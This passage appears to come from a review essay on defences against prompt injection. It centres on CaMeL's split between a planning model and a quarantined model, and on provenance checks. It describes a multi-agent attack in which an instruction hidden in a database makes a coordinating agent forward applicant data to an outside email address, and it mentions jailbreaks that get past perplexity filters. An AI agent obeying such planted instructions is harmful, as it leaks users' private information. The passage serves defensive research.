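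These signs are better at predicting whether a defence will hold than whether its ideas will prove useful. The heuristic votes over noisy images in 2017 had no guarantee, but the certificates of 2019 used the same kind of vote. One-step adversarial training would also have looked unpromising, and a reviewer who accepted only defences with proofs would have rejected both it and the heuristic votes.

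### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives AI agents a separation like the one in parameterised queries. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two language models. The planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the untrusted text that the tools return. It writes a Python program that sets which tools to call and in what order. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but cannot call tools.

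An interpreter runs the program and stores in variables whatever the quarantined model extracts. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each variable carries a record of where its value came from and who may read it, an approach with roots in computer-security research from the 1970s and 1980s. The interpreter checks these records before each tool call, so it can refuse to email private information to someone who isn't permitted to see it.

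Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the central guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls allowed by a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text may determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it cannot add a new one. This holds whatever an attacker writes, whether gibberish or fluent English. An injection can still change a value, for example by making a summary false, and then the protection depends on the rules the interpreter enforces.

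Much of the evidence on performance comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as managing email and booking travel, according to *AgentArmor* (2025). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the benchmark's injections while completing tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss of performance fairly modest. Like other plan-then-execute systems, CaMeL suits only some tasks.

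Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL when it was new, after seeing "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years. He is not a neutral judge, since CaMeL builds on his own proposal. But the design already gave readers a reason for confidence that did not depend on a list of defeated attacks.

Later work also exposed a limit to the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They hid an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated them as a trusted request and sent the email.

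Each agent had followed a plan based on what it took to be its user's request, but the system as a whole had let an attacker add an action. The team proved that, under a mild assumption, this weakness exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted text. They fixed it by passing untrusted values between agents through a separate channel. On their benchmark, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The fix made agents somewhat worse at their tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

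A careful reader could have noticed this limit in 2025, because the guarantee covered only a single agent with a trusted user. The repair was progressive in Lakatos's sense, because it kept the original idea and extended it to a case the first version had left out.

### Is the field still young?

Some of the uncertainty that Jain and colleagues relied on in 2023 is gone. Attackers have since produced optimised strings that pass at least some perplexity filters, and people and language models can write readable jailbreaks without an optimiser. Nasr and colleagues describe jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of problems that researchers have studied for a decade. Researchers would now learn very little from another paper that tests a gibberish filter against unmodified GCG.

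Other questions are still new, such as how injections spread between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to build their own benchmark to study this. Even a weak defence against such spread might reveal something that nobody could have predicted from image classifiers. The field's youth is therefore a better reason to study a particular unanswered question than to excuse every defence.

Not knowing whether a defence will produce a lasting idea is no reason for a reviewer to reject it or for a company to deploy it. The reviewer can still reject a paper for a vague threat model or a weak test, because those faults are already visible. The company's users need protection now, and it can measure how many current attacks the defence stops, how easily an informed attacker gets past it and how many legitimate requests it blocks. Jain and colleagues treated the two decisions separately, as they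 thought the perplexity filter was too disruptive to use on its own but still worth studying.
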